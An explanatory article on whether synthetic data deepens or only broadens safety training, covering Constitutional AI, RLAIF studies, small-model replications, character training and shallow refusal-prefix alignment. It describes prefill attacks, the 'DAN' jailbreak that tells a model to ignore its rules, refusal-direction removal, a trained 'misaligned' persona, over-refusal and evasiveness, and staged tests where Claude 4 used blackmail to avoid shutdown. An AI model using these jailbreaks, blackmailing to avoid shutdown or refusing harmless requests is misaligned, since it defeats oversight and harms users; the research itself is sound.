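# Synthetic safety data: has more of it made safety training deeper or only broader?

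## What synthetic safety data is, and what deeper or broader training would mean

Synthetic safety data consists of training examples of safe behaviour for which an AI model produced the responses, the labels or the whole text. Safe behaviour includes declining to help with a break-in, answering a worried parent's question about household poisons instead of refusing it, and, for a model that operates a computer, leaving other people's accounts alone. When developers first trained assistants on feedback, only people could supply good enough examples. Models now supply a large part of them, so the amount of safety data depends much less on how many people a developer can hire. The extra data may extend safe behaviour to more kinds of request, or it may make that behaviour harder to undo and more likely to carry over to situations the model's training didn't cover.

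### Training stages

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model processes trillions of tokens (word pieces) from sources such as web pages, code and scientific papers, and training adjusts its parameters so that it predicts each next token better. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a total of about 8 trillion tokens for A.X K2, a model from the Korean company SK Telecom. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.8 trillion for a model from the developer Reflection. After pretraining, a model can continue almost any text, including harmful text, but it is not yet an assistant.

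In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses, and the model learns to imitate those responses by predicting them from the prompts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score often comes from a preference model, which has learned from many comparisons between two responses to predict which one a judge would choose. The judges are people in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), while a model does the judging in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

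Most safety examples enter during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Unlike pretraining text, the replies a particular assistant should give do not already exist, so there will be few examples where people must write or label them. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) says RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that one such label costs about $1 in 2026, and sometimes more than $10; a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. At those prices, 50,000 comparisons would cost $50,000 or more from people and under $500 from a model. People also have to label again if a developer changes its mind about, for example, how an assistant should treat medical questions. Bai and colleagues gave this delay as one of their reasons for using a model.

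However, easier generation has not made safety a large part of the training mix. SK Telecom synthesised new safety examples for A.X K2, but they made up only about 82,900 of its 9.05 million fine-tuning examples, or 0.9%. Reflection trained a separate "teacher" model for safety and alignment and later merged what it had learned into Beam. Safety examples made up only 1.6% of that teacher's fine-tuning data and 5% of its reinforcement learning mix.

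### The generation recipe

The common method starts with a prompt and a written principle. A model uses the principle to write or judge a response, a filter removes bad results, and the developer trains on the rest.

Bai and colleagues illustrate the writing step with a user who wants to get into a neighbour's wifi. A model trained only for helpfulness recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the model to point out what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and then to rewrite the reply without those faults. The new version calls the plan an invasion of privacy and warns of legal trouble. The training example pairs the original prompt with the rewritten reply. It leaves out the critique and the instructions, so the trained model has to produce the better reply without them.

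In the judging step, a model receives a conversation, two candidate replies marked A and B, and a principle, such as a request to pick the less harmful reply. The probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" become the label, and a preference model learns from many such labels.

Filters matter more in recent recipes. SK Telecom sorted its safety prompts into 50 combinations of subject and task, each with its own specification, and had a model write reasoning and an answer that followed it. SK Telecom then removed samples with leftover unsafe content, the wrong language, leaked formatting or too much refusal. Reflection used a model judge to discard responses that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. A filter for harm alone would have let the needless refusals through.

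Any of these parts can be synthetic. Bai and colleagues used 182,831 prompts to provoke harmful replies, and a model wrote 140,335 of them, about three quarters. Models also produced the replies and the comparisons. About 34,000 safety examples in A.X K2's data also contain reasoning that a model wrote before the answer. A training example can also be a document with no user or reply. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic texts about the document that describes how the model should behave, which developers call a constitution, a model spec or a safety policy, with little difference in meaning.

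Bai and colleagues used no human labels for harmfulness, but people still wrote their 16 principles, 42,496 of the prompts, and the worked examples that showed the model how to critique and judge. People also supplied 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, and the model that did the rewriting had already been trained on human feedback. In Anthropic's later work on Claude's character, Claude generated all the data, but Willison (2024) quotes the company's remark that the process still relied on "human researchers closely checking how each trait changes the model's behavior."

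So people now write the principles and inspect the results instead of labelling single replies, which changes the kind of error to expect. Lambert's rule of thumb is that synthetic preference data has much less noise than human preference data but much more bias. Human labellers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out in a large dataset. But a model that misapplies a principle is likely to do so in much the same way throughout, so adding more examples from the same model will not average out the error.

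In *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that Claude uses the constitution to produce four kinds of training data: material for learning and understanding the constitution, conversations in which it might be relevant, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses. Future Claude models can then train on all of these. Claude models also helped write the constitution. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) credit named staff, outside reviewers and several Claude models, which commented on drafts and in many cases supplied first-draft text.

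Most of the new constitution explains reasons, whereas its predecessor was a list of standalone principles. Anthropic now thinks that a model needs to know why it should behave in a certain way to judge well in new situations. Askell and colleagues worry that a model that learns a bare rule always to recommend professional help when emotions come up, even when this does the person no good, might come to treat covering itself as more important than helping. This is a hypothesis about generalisation, and the January post reports no experiment on it and gives no figures for how much of each kind of data Anthropic makes.

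### Harmful-response rate and KL divergence

The most common measure of safety training is the harmful-response rate, the share of test prompts that get a harmful answer. When the prompts are adversarial, meaning designed to get past the model's training, researchers usually call this the attack success rate. The rate means little without a measure of over-refusal, which is how often the model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything scores 0%. On Reflection's own conversational test, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, which leaves a harmful-response rate of about 11%. It complied with 81.5% of harmless requests and refused or redirected the rest.

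KL divergence looks inside the reply. At every position a language model gives each possible next token a probability, and KL divergence measures how far one model's probabilities are from another's:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(z) · ln( q(z) / p(z) )

Here q(z) and p(z) are the probabilities that the two models give to token z, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose a reply to the wifi request can open only with "Sorry" or "Sure". The model before safety training (p) gives each word a probability of 0.5. After safety training, the model (q) gives "Sorry" 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. If the two models assign identical probabilities thirty tokens later, the divergence there is zero, which means safety training made no difference at that point. A large value shows only that training changed the model's output, and a new writing style would also raise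 it.

### Coverage, far generalisation, token depth and persistence

Researchers use "deep" for different properties, and neither of the two described here implies the other. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, treats alignment as deep when the KL divergence from the base model stays high throughout replies to safety prompts but low on general prompts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write that their best methods "went deeper", meaning the methods taught reasons as well as actions.

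Breadth is simpler. It means coverage, the range of situations a model handles safely because similar ones were in its training data. A chatbot whose data held many refusals to break into wifi networks and email accounts will probably also decline to open a stranger's doorbell camera. If it does worse in Korean, its developer can add Korean prompts. More data fairly reliably extends coverage if the new examples differ from the old ones, and gaps appear where they don't. Kutasov and colleagues report that nearly all the environments in which Anthropic trained Claude 4 to be harmless were chats without tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but in staged scenarios where the model could act by itself, Claude 4 sometimes used blackmail to avoid a shutdown.

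Far generalisation is safe behaviour in situations unlike any in the safety data. For example, a model that has only learned to decline bad requests in chat might come across a colleague's password while searching an office's files for an invoice. Nobody has asked it for anything harmful, so there is nothing to refuse, but it should still leave the password alone. Coverage can grow without improving far generalisation. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on ethical dilemmas resembling those in their test, its test score improved, but its behaviour in separate automated audits did not. Li and colleagues found that models can also differ when coverage is the same. They trained two models on documents about different model specs, then gave both identical alignment fine-tuning. The models came out with different values, which coverage in the fine-tuning stage cannot explain.

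Token depth is how far into a reply safety training still changes what the model writes. It matters when an interface lets users write the opening words of the model's reply. Someone who wants a neighbour's wifi password can make the reply begin with "Sure, here is how", and whether the model then continues or declines depends on its token depth. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) uses the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that mainly changes the first few tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal. It found that the KL divergence between safety-trained models and their counterparts without safety training was largely in those first tokens. It also found that making a model without safety training likelier to begin with a refusal was enough to make it about as safe, on its measure, as a safety-trained one. A model can therefore have a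 low harmful-response rate on ordinary prompts with almost no token depth.

Depth can also grow without new kinds of prompt. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) staged the order of training and measured how much less probable safety training made each token in 200 unsafe replies. Staging raised the average reduction between positions 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithms are natural, the typical unsafe token went from about 27 times less probable to about 8,000 times less probable. The replies came from the same distribution as the training data, so the result is not evidence about far generalisation.

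Persistence is how much safe behaviour survives later training or competing incentives. A shop might fine-tune a safe model on its own customer-service conversations, which have nothing to do with safety. If the model declines the wifi request before this fine-tuning but helps with it afterwards, its safety did not persist, however many kinds of request it had covered. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) tests for this by fine-tuning on data with no safety examples and measuring safety again.

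Results on persistence are mixed. Earlier studies of chat models found that even harmless later training can erode safety. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models that use simulated tools on 144 multi-step tasks, in which they could cause harm by handling legitimate requests carelessly. The models kept 84% of the gain from safety training after later training for helpfulness, although the researchers had expected most of it to disappear. The amount of safety data also seems to matter. In *LoX* (2025), a model aligned on 22,500 examples had an attack success rate of 33% after later fine-tuning, compared with 15% for one aligned on 65,600. This is evidence that a larger dataset can make safety training more persistent as well as broader, but the experiment varied only the number of examples, not whether models or people wrote them.

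## Constitutional AI and early RLAIF: what was measured

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran experiments to replace people as the source of harmlessness labels. They started with an assistant that had been trained with human feedback only to be helpful and would help with nearly any request, including harmful ones. This assistant wrote much of the training data for a new assistant that would not help with harmful requests. Their largest models had 52 billion parameters.

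### Critique and revision

The first stage produces rewritten replies for supervised fine-tuning, as in the neighbour's wifi example. The helpful assistant answers a red-team prompt, written to provoke a harmful reply, and the researchers' program then picks one of the 16 principles at random. Each principle consists of an instruction to critique the reply and an instruction to rewrite it. Many of the 16 are slightly different wordings of an instruction to remove anything harmful, unethical or illegal. A few are narrower, such as one about what is suitable for young children and another about what a sensitive friend or therapist would say.

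The rewritten reply has the same format as the original, so the program can critique and revise it again using a newly drawn principle. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds for each prompt. In one of their sample chains, someone asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The assistant first suggests going at busy hours and taking small items. The first revision already advises against theft and mentions food banks, and the second critique contains no objections. The third critique is that the reply should condemn theft more strongly. The fourth is that talk of illegality is too intense for young children, so the last revision leaves out the law and says that stealing is wrong and hurts people. Nothing in the question suggested a child, so the fourth critique presumably came from the principle drawn in that round.

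The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones made small improvements. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, so Bai and colleagues tried asking for rewrites without them. This made the rewrites less harmless with small models but made no noticeable difference with large ones. The researchers kept the critiques anyway, partly because they let people see some of the model's reasoning.

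A preference model trained on human judgements scored the replies in these comparisons. Harmlessness scores rose with each round of revision and helpfulness scores fell, although Bai and colleagues warn that such scores become less reliable at the high end. Adding principles did not raise the harmlessness scores. They expected more principles to make the replies more varied, which would give the later reinforcement learning more to explore, but they did not quantify this. The lack of improvement in harmlessness is weak evidence about whether a broader constitution helps, because many of the 16 principles overlap. Principles on more distinct subjects might have made a difference.

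Crowdworkers wrote some of the red-team prompts in conversations where they tried to bait a model into harmful statements. A pretrained model wrote the rest, using existing prompts as examples. Because it was continuing a pattern, its prompts probably resemble the earlier ones and may have widened coverage less than you would expect from their number. The first stage produced four revisions for each of the 182,831 prompts, or about 731,000 harmless replies. To keep the new assistant helpful, Bai and colleagues added about 271,000 ordinary helpful replies, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the mixture for one epoch.

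### AI comparisons and reinforcement learning

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two replies to each red-team prompt. A feedback model, usually a pretrained model with no fine-tuning, chooses between them using principles from a second set of 16. Under one of these principles, it picks the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Suppose one reply to the wifi request explains why the plan is a bad idea, and the other does the same but then names an app. The feedback model might give the first a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2, and the preference model learns to reproduce those probabilities.

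Keeping the feedback model's probabilities worked much better than rounding them to 1 and 0. But when the model reasoned in writing before choosing, the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1 anyway, because it had typically already picked a reply in its reasoning. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so that no single judgement could have much influence. Without this limit, the final assistant learned to give more extreme replies.

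Before relying on AI labels, the researchers checked whether models could judge replies. They wrote 438 pairs of replies, about half of them deliberately difficult, and decided in advance which reply in each pair was better. The larger models were considerably more accurate when they wrote out their reasoning. The trend across sizes suggested that models somewhat larger than 52 billion parameters would match preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

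The final preference model learned from harmlessness comparisons by the feedback model and helpfulness comparisons by people. During reinforcement learning, it scored replies to all the earlier prompts and nearly a million new ones.

| Data | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts | Crowdworkers | 42,496 |
| Red-team prompts | Model | 140,335 |
| Harmlessness comparisons | Model | 182,831 |
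| Helpfulness comparisons | Crowdworkers | 135,296 |
| Extra red-team prompts for reinforcement learning | Model | 491,142 |
| Extra helpfulness prompts for reinforcement learning | Model | 474,300 |

By this point, people had written only about 6% of the red-team prompts in use. The new assistant's training text never includes the principles, and OpenAI later called this a weakness of the method.

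All the reinforcement learning runs used the same prompts, including the runs for comparison models that learned from human harmlessness labels, so a difference between the assistants could not come from one having seen more kinds of request in that stage. But the assistants with AI labels started from the model fine-tuned on revisions, while those with human labels started from a pretrained model.

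### How crowdworkers judged the result

Most of the evaluation came from crowdworkers in open-ended conversations. At each step, a worker wrote a message, received replies from two different models, and chose the better one. Bai and colleagues collected 10,274 helpfulness comparisons and 8,135 harmlessness comparisons across 24 snapshots, which were copies of the models saved at different points in training. Each snapshot therefore took part in about 680 harmlessness comparisons on average.

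Workers' choices between the models' replies were converted into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Only the differences between Elo scores are meaningful. On the usual scale, a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their comparisons. A higher harmlessness score is therefore evidence that workers preferred a model's replies, but it cannot be converted into a harmful-response rate.

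The model fine-tuned only on revisions scored higher on harmlessness than the purely helpful assistant, but lower than the one trained on human harmlessness labels. After reinforcement learning with AI labels, it scored higher than both. Having the feedback model write out its reasoning made the assistant slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

The workers' conversations were new but, as Bai and colleagues note, similar in distribution to those in the training data, so the comparison tests coverage. A worker who tried the wifi request, or something close to it, was asking for the kind of thing the assistant had trained on extensively.

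The instructions to crowdworkers also complicate the comparison with human labels. Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, often avoided a subject altogether. It learned this from the labels, because crowdworkers had chosen the more harmless of two replies and few replies are more harmless than a flat refusal. When asked about the best career path for a woman, it said only that it was unable to respond. The new assistant recommended any career she was passionate about and mentioned equal opportunities and flexibility.

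For the new evaluation, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer the less evasive reply when two were equally harmless. This penalised the assistant trained on human labels for evasiveness that its own labellers had rewarded. The researchers think the change lowered that assistant's harmlessness score and raised that of the purely helpful assistant, and the gap between the two was indeed much smaller than in their earlier work. The score of the assistant trained on human labels even fell late in training, which they attribute to growing evasiveness. If they are right, the score measures evasiveness as well as harm.

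The AI labels did not have this problem, because several of the feedback model's principles were to avoid preachy, accusatory or overreactive replies. So the labels used to train the two assistants differed both in the standard applied and in whether a person or a model applied it. The comparison is good evidence that a developer can write down a new standard and quickly get an assistant that meets it, but much weaker evidence that AI labels make a model less harmful than human labels collected under the same instructions would.

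A second measure avoids part of this difficulty. In earlier red-teaming, workers had rated from 0 to 4 how far they succeeded in getting a model to say something harmful, and a flat refusal should earn a low rating. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to predict these ratings, then used it to score 256 replies to each of 64 hand-picked prompts kept out of training. As training went on, the purely helpful assistant became more harmful by this score, while the assistants trained with human labels and with AI labels became less harmful. The researchers caution that different workers may have used the scale differently. The 64 prompts were also red-team prompts for a chat assistant, so they tested new requests more than new kinds of situation.

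Assistants trained too long with reinforcement learning became too harsh with people who sent harmful prompts, or attached the same comforting phrases to most of their replies. One told a user who had asked about white superiority that "you are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The preference model gave warm phrases a high score, so the assistant kept producing them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it. Softer labels, averaging over many principles and rewriting some principles seemed to help, but the researchers judged this mostly by looking at samples. A harmful-response rate would not have revealed the repeated phrases, because they are harmless. Stock phrases at the start of a reply, such as a standard refusal, matter more for token depth.

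Bai and colleagues did not test how the amount of data affected the results. The closest they came was training versions of the first-stage model on one, two, three or four revisions per prompt. But later revisions were meant to be better, so quality changed along with quantity. A proper test would have been to train one assistant on, for example, 20,000 AI comparisons and another on 180,000 from the same source.

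The Constitutional AI paper also did not test token depth, which could have been tested by starting a reply with "Sure thing, you can use an app" and letting the assistant continue. It did not test persistence either, which would have required training the finished assistant on something else and then repeating the harmlessness comparisons. The terms for these properties mostly came later, and the paper did describe robustness to red-team attacks as unfinished work. It suggested pursuing this with much more automated red-teaming and with fresh AI labels for the assistant's latest replies.

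### The same comparisons with human and AI labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) isolated the effect of the labels more cleanly, because their experiment had no critique-and-revision stage. They used Anthropic's public harmlessness data, which has more than 40,000 training examples, each a conversation with two possible replies and a human choice between them. They trained one preference model on the human choices and another on choices that PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, made for the same pairs. They then used each preference model to train the same small assistant, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, with reinforcement learning.

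AI judges often favor an answer because of its position. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, PaLM 2 Large still chose the same position 18% of the time. The smallest PaLM 2 model did so 56% of the time, which makes it almost useless as a judge without a correction. To reduce this bias, the researchers asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

During reinforcement learning, the assistant maximised

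(1 − β) · r − β · D(q‖p)

where r is the preference model's score for a reply, and D(q‖p) is the KL divergence between the assistant being trained (q) and the one it started from (p). With β set at 0.05, the second term is a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is meant to stop the assistant from finding odd text that scores well, but it may also favour shallow changes. It adds up over the whole reply, so if changing the first few words is enough to make the reply harmless, that is a cheap way to earn the reward. Lee and colleagues did not examine where in the replies the changes fell.

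Human raters, three per item, then judged each reply as harmless or harmful. The harmless share was 88% for the assistant trained with AI labels, 76% for the one trained with human labels, and 64% for the starting model. These differences are statistically significant. Correcting for reply length slightly widened the gap between the AI-label and human-label assistants, to 91% against 78%.

This result is more convincing than the Elo comparison on the narrow question of who should label. It is also a little puzzling, because the preference model trained on AI labels agreed with fewer held-out human preferences (69.7%) than the one trained on human labels (72.1%). Lee and colleagues conclude that this kind of accuracy is an imperfect guide to a preference model's usefulness. One possible explanation is that a single model applied one standard consistently while crowdworkers disagreed with each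 other, but the experiment did not test this.

The test prompts came from a held-out part of the same dataset as the training prompts, so this result also measures coverage. The paper reports no over-refusal rate for the harmless assistants. Its helpfulness comparison is for assistants trained separately on helpfulness data, where AI and human labels gave about equal results.

The harmlessness labels also came from a much larger model than the one being trained, so the small assistant may have improved because the labeling model was more capable. Lee and colleagues tested a labeling model of the same size only on summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the labeling model was larger, a difference that was not significant. For summaries, they also trained on a larger dataset that combined human and AI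 labels. Raters preferred that model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, so adding synthetic labels brought no improvement there.

### Small open models

Outside the large laboratories, people have repeated the recipe on small models. *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) describes one attempt by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. Its team prompted Mistral 7B Instruct, a model with few safeguards, to critique and revise its own replies to about 42,600 of Anthropic's red-team prompts. They used half the results for supervised fine-tuning and the other half for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate preference model. The revised reply was always treated as the better one, so this version needed no judge to compare them.

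The safety test had only ten prompts, one of them about how people hack into wifi. The trained model avoided undesirable content on all ten, and a baseline without the constitutional data did so on five. The team then added a well-known jailbreak that tells the model to ignore its rules and act as "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now". With the jailbreak, the trained model avoided undesirable content on five prompts and the baseline on one, a difference that could easily be chance with so few prompts. The model trained with supervised fine-tuning alone had the same scores as the one trained with both stages.

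Hugging Face also varied how much constitutional data went into the fine-tuning mix, which none of the larger studies had done. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness over two turns of conversation, rose from about 6.25 to 6.38 when constitutional data made up 15% of the mix, and kept rising with more. The team suspected that the gain came from the general quality of Mistral 7B Instruct, which had written the data. They did not publish safety results for the different mixtures, so the experiment does not show how the volume of data affects safety.

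Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, trained Meta's Llama 3-8B on 10,000 revised replies and then on 5,000 comparisons judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a separate collection of harmful requests, fell from 71% to 42%, a large improvement for 15,000 examples, but the model still complied with about two in five requests. Average helpfulness on MT-Bench fell by 9.8%, mostly in the second turn.

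The trained model also began to repeat itself, thanking the user and wishing them a great day several times after finishing an answer. Zhang traced this to the revised replies in the first stage, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis. This is plausible, but Zhang did not confirm it by retraining on cleaned data. More examples from the same source would have contained emojis too. Zhang concludes that a model has to reach a certain size before it can improve itself in this way. One 8-billion-parameter model is weak evidence for that, especially since Hugging Face got a usable result with a 7-billion-parameter model.

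Size may also matter less than the particular model. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Phan (2025) tried critique and revision on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, without training them on the results. They disabled each model's refusals by removing a single direction from its internal activity, then gave it 90 harmful requests. The two models based on Llama greatly reduced the harm in their replies. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 improved little, often because their critiques found nothing wrong, and some critiques suggested ways to make a harmful reply more effective. When Llama 3.1 failed, it often identified the problem and added a warning but left the harmful content in place.

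A training set built from replies like these would have been large, synthetic and partly unsafe. The models could still sometimes recognise the harm, however. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5 directly whether a situation was wrong, it almost always answered no, and its accuracy on a test of everyday morality fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance. Yet it still classified harmful situations fairly well in multiple-choice form. A model might therefore be a poor critic but a passable judge between A and B, though Chacón Menke and Phan did not test the judging stage.

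### Whether a trained character holds after an out-of-character reply

None of these experiments tested whether the trained behaviour would survive once a conversation had begun to depart from it. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, November 2025) reported a test close to this. It studied character training, in which a developer shapes an assistant's manner and apparent values as well as what it will refuse. Companies had done this privately, and the researchers wanted a public version that others could inspect.

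The researchers wrote 11 constitutions, each with about ten first-person statements. Most describe a style, such as sarcastic, poetic or nonchalant. Three are more about values: "loving"; "flourishing", which puts the good of humanity first; and "misaligned", which hides malice in helpful-looking advice. A sarcastic model and a loving one might both decline to say where to buy steroids, but in very different words. The researchers trained three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, for each persona.

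The first step is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. The larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers prompts in character with the constitution in its context. The small model answers the same prompts without the constitution, and DPO trains it to prefer the larger model's replies. The training examples omit the constitution, much as in Anthropic's method.

In the second step the small model, now partly in character, writes about itself. It answers ten reflective prompts 1,000 times each, for example by writing a letter to an earlier version of itself or a Wikipedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues fine-tuned the model on these 12,000 transcripts, which they call synthetic introspective data. The transcripts are meant to fill in details of the character that the short constitution leaves out.

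In the test, the original model, without character training, answers a user's question in its usual helpful style. The user then says "Tell me more", and the trained model writes the next reply. For example, if the question is about a neighbour's barking dog, the original Llama model gives a careful numbered list of measures. If the trained model's persona is nonchalant but shallow, it might continue the list to match the conversation so far, whereas a well-trained model should return to its persona and tell the user not to stress about it.

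A classifier predicted which of the 11 personas had written each second reply. The F1 score combines the share of a persona's replies that the classifier identifies with the share of its predictions for that persona that are correct, and has a maximum of 1.

| Model | Distillation only | With introspective data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

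The introspective data improved the score for all three models, and most for the one that had been weakest. In a related test, the researchers added instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY" to 500 prompts and checked whether the character remained. On average, the fully trained models kept it better than models trained only by distillation, and much better than models that were only given the constitution as an instruction.

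Maiya and colleagues describe the out-of-character reply as a prefill attack. In the usual kind, an attacker supplies the opening words of the reply itself, but here the trained model starts a fresh reply after an earlier one that did not fit its character. The test therefore measures depth in a conversation more than token depth. The earlier reply was also ordinary rather than harmful. An equivalent safety test would measure how an assistant responds to "Tell me more" after it has already told someone how to get into a neighbour's wifi.

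Another, simpler explanation for part of the gain is that the introspective data gave the models their first practice in this training at staying in character over several turns. It included 2,000 long conversations, while every example in the distillation step was one prompt and one reply. That would extend coverage to a new format, but it could look like depth on a test with two turns. The introspective data also added about 8 million tokens of training to the earlier 6 million or so. Maiya and colleagues did not vary the amount, variety or source of the introspective data, and they suggest doing so to find out why it works.

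The study has better evidence that training changed more than the constitutions spelled out. The researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing which, and had another model infer the choice from its reply. Across 25,000 such replies, trained models chose the traits in their constitution more often and opposing traits less often, although the constitutions listed only what the character should be like. But the method works just as readily for bad characters. The misaligned persona came to prefer being argumentative and less remorseful, and its Llama version fell from 67.4% to 53.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, probably because it had learned to give subtly wrong answers.

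A model can stay in character without taking on the character's beliefs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examined this using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to estimate what the model treats as true. Character fine-tuning could produce fluent role-play while changing those estimates surprisingly little. In emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave widely, the estimates shifted well beyond the subject of the training data. Maiya and colleagues' method fell between the two, and on the larger model in the comparison, the character's view of the world began to appear in the estimates as well as in the replies.

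## Repeated refusal phrases and the first words of a reply

The first few words of a refusal largely determine the rest of the reply, so it matters if safety training mostly teaches a model to repeat a stock opening. The best-studied examples are two open models, Meta's Llama-2-Chat (2023) and Google's Gemma (2024). Both companies also released the base models, which had only been pretrained. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues compared each base model with its safety-trained version to find out where in a reply the training had made a difference.

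### How Meta and Google made the refusals

According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta first had annotators write both prompts meant to provoke unsafe behaviour and safe replies to them. Meta stopped after a few thousand examples because the model's safe replies were often more detailed than the annotators'. It then switched to RLHF, in which people chose the safest of several replies written by the model.

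Synthetic refusals came from a further step called safety context distillation. Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before an adversarial prompt and had the model reply. It then fine-tuned the model on the prompt and reply without the instruction. Annotators had sorted the prompts by type of risk, so Meta could use a more specific answer template for each type. For misinformation, Meta instructed the model to refute the false claim, give evidence and point to other sources.

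In Meta's example, a user asks for a silly guide arguing that the moon landing was faked. With the general instruction, the reply starts "I can't satisfy your request". With the template, it starts "I cannot provide a response to this prompt", although the template specified a refutation first. This is only one example, but it suggests how distillation could produce many refusals with nearly the same opening.

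Distillation sometimes made good replies vaguer. Meta therefore scored both versions with its safety reward model, a preference model trained on people's safety judgements, and kept the distilled reply only if it scored higher. In describing this step, Meta doesn't report how many distilled replies it kept, so the synthetic share of the refusals is unknown.

*Gemma* (2024) describes fine-tuning Google's Gemma models on a mix of synthetic and human-written examples, followed by RLHF with human preferences. Google filtered unsafe outputs and duplicates from the synthetic examples, but it doesn't say what share of the mix they made up or whether people or models wrote the safety refusals.

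### The refusal-prefix shortcut

Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma on the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma opened 96.7% with "I am unable".

The researchers then gave the base models the same instructions, but supplied the opening words of the reply themselves. These are the harmful-response rates with three of the openings they tried:

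| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

In ordinary text, people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to do what they were asked. So a base model given this opening in reply to the neighbour's wifi request will probably complete the refusal, even though it has had no safety training.

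Safety training could exploit this. As an illustration, suppose it teaches the Llama base model to open 96% of its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" and changes nothing else. The harmful-response rate would be

0.96 × 2.1% + 0.04 × 68.6% ≈ 4.8%

A developer would see the rate fall from 68.6% to under 5%, although nothing had changed later in the reply. The figure depends on the opening, and would be about 17% with "I apologize" alone. The calculation also assumes that the remaining 4% of replies are as harmful as the base model's, whereas many of Llama-2-Chat's other openings were probably refusals in different words. The real Llama-2-Chat's rate was between 0% and 1.5% in these tests, so its training did more than change the opening words, but it may only have made the refusals more consistent.

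To find out whether real safety training had resulted in the shortcut, Qi and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 without safeguards write a harmful answer to each instruction. They then measured the KL divergence between the safety-trained and base models' next-token predictions at every position in these answers. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer was past those tokens, the safety-trained model predicted the next words much as the base model did.

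### Why more refusals do not fix it

The probability of a harmful reply is a product:

P(harmful reply) = P(first token) × P(rest of the reply, given the first token)

If training brings the first factor close to zero, the product is also close to zero, even if the second factor is still 1. In that case, the model has learned not to start the harmful reply but would still finish one that had been started for it.

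Ordinary refusal examples do little to change the second factor. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives it. Suppose the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01, and a typical later word, given the words before it, a probability of 0.9. The losses are 4.6 and 0.1, so training mostly corrects the opening.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) proves a version of this. If the base model already gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, then its probabilities at those positions have a gradient smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. For ε = 0.01, the limit is about 0.14C. But in the two Llama base models the paper measured, later tokens had an average probability of only about 0.5, which makes the limit too loose to guarantee anything. The measurements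 do support the weaker claim that later tokens are easier to predict, so the model learns less from them. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens influence every later prediction, so more of the loss contributes to correcting the parameters behind them, whatever the alignment method.

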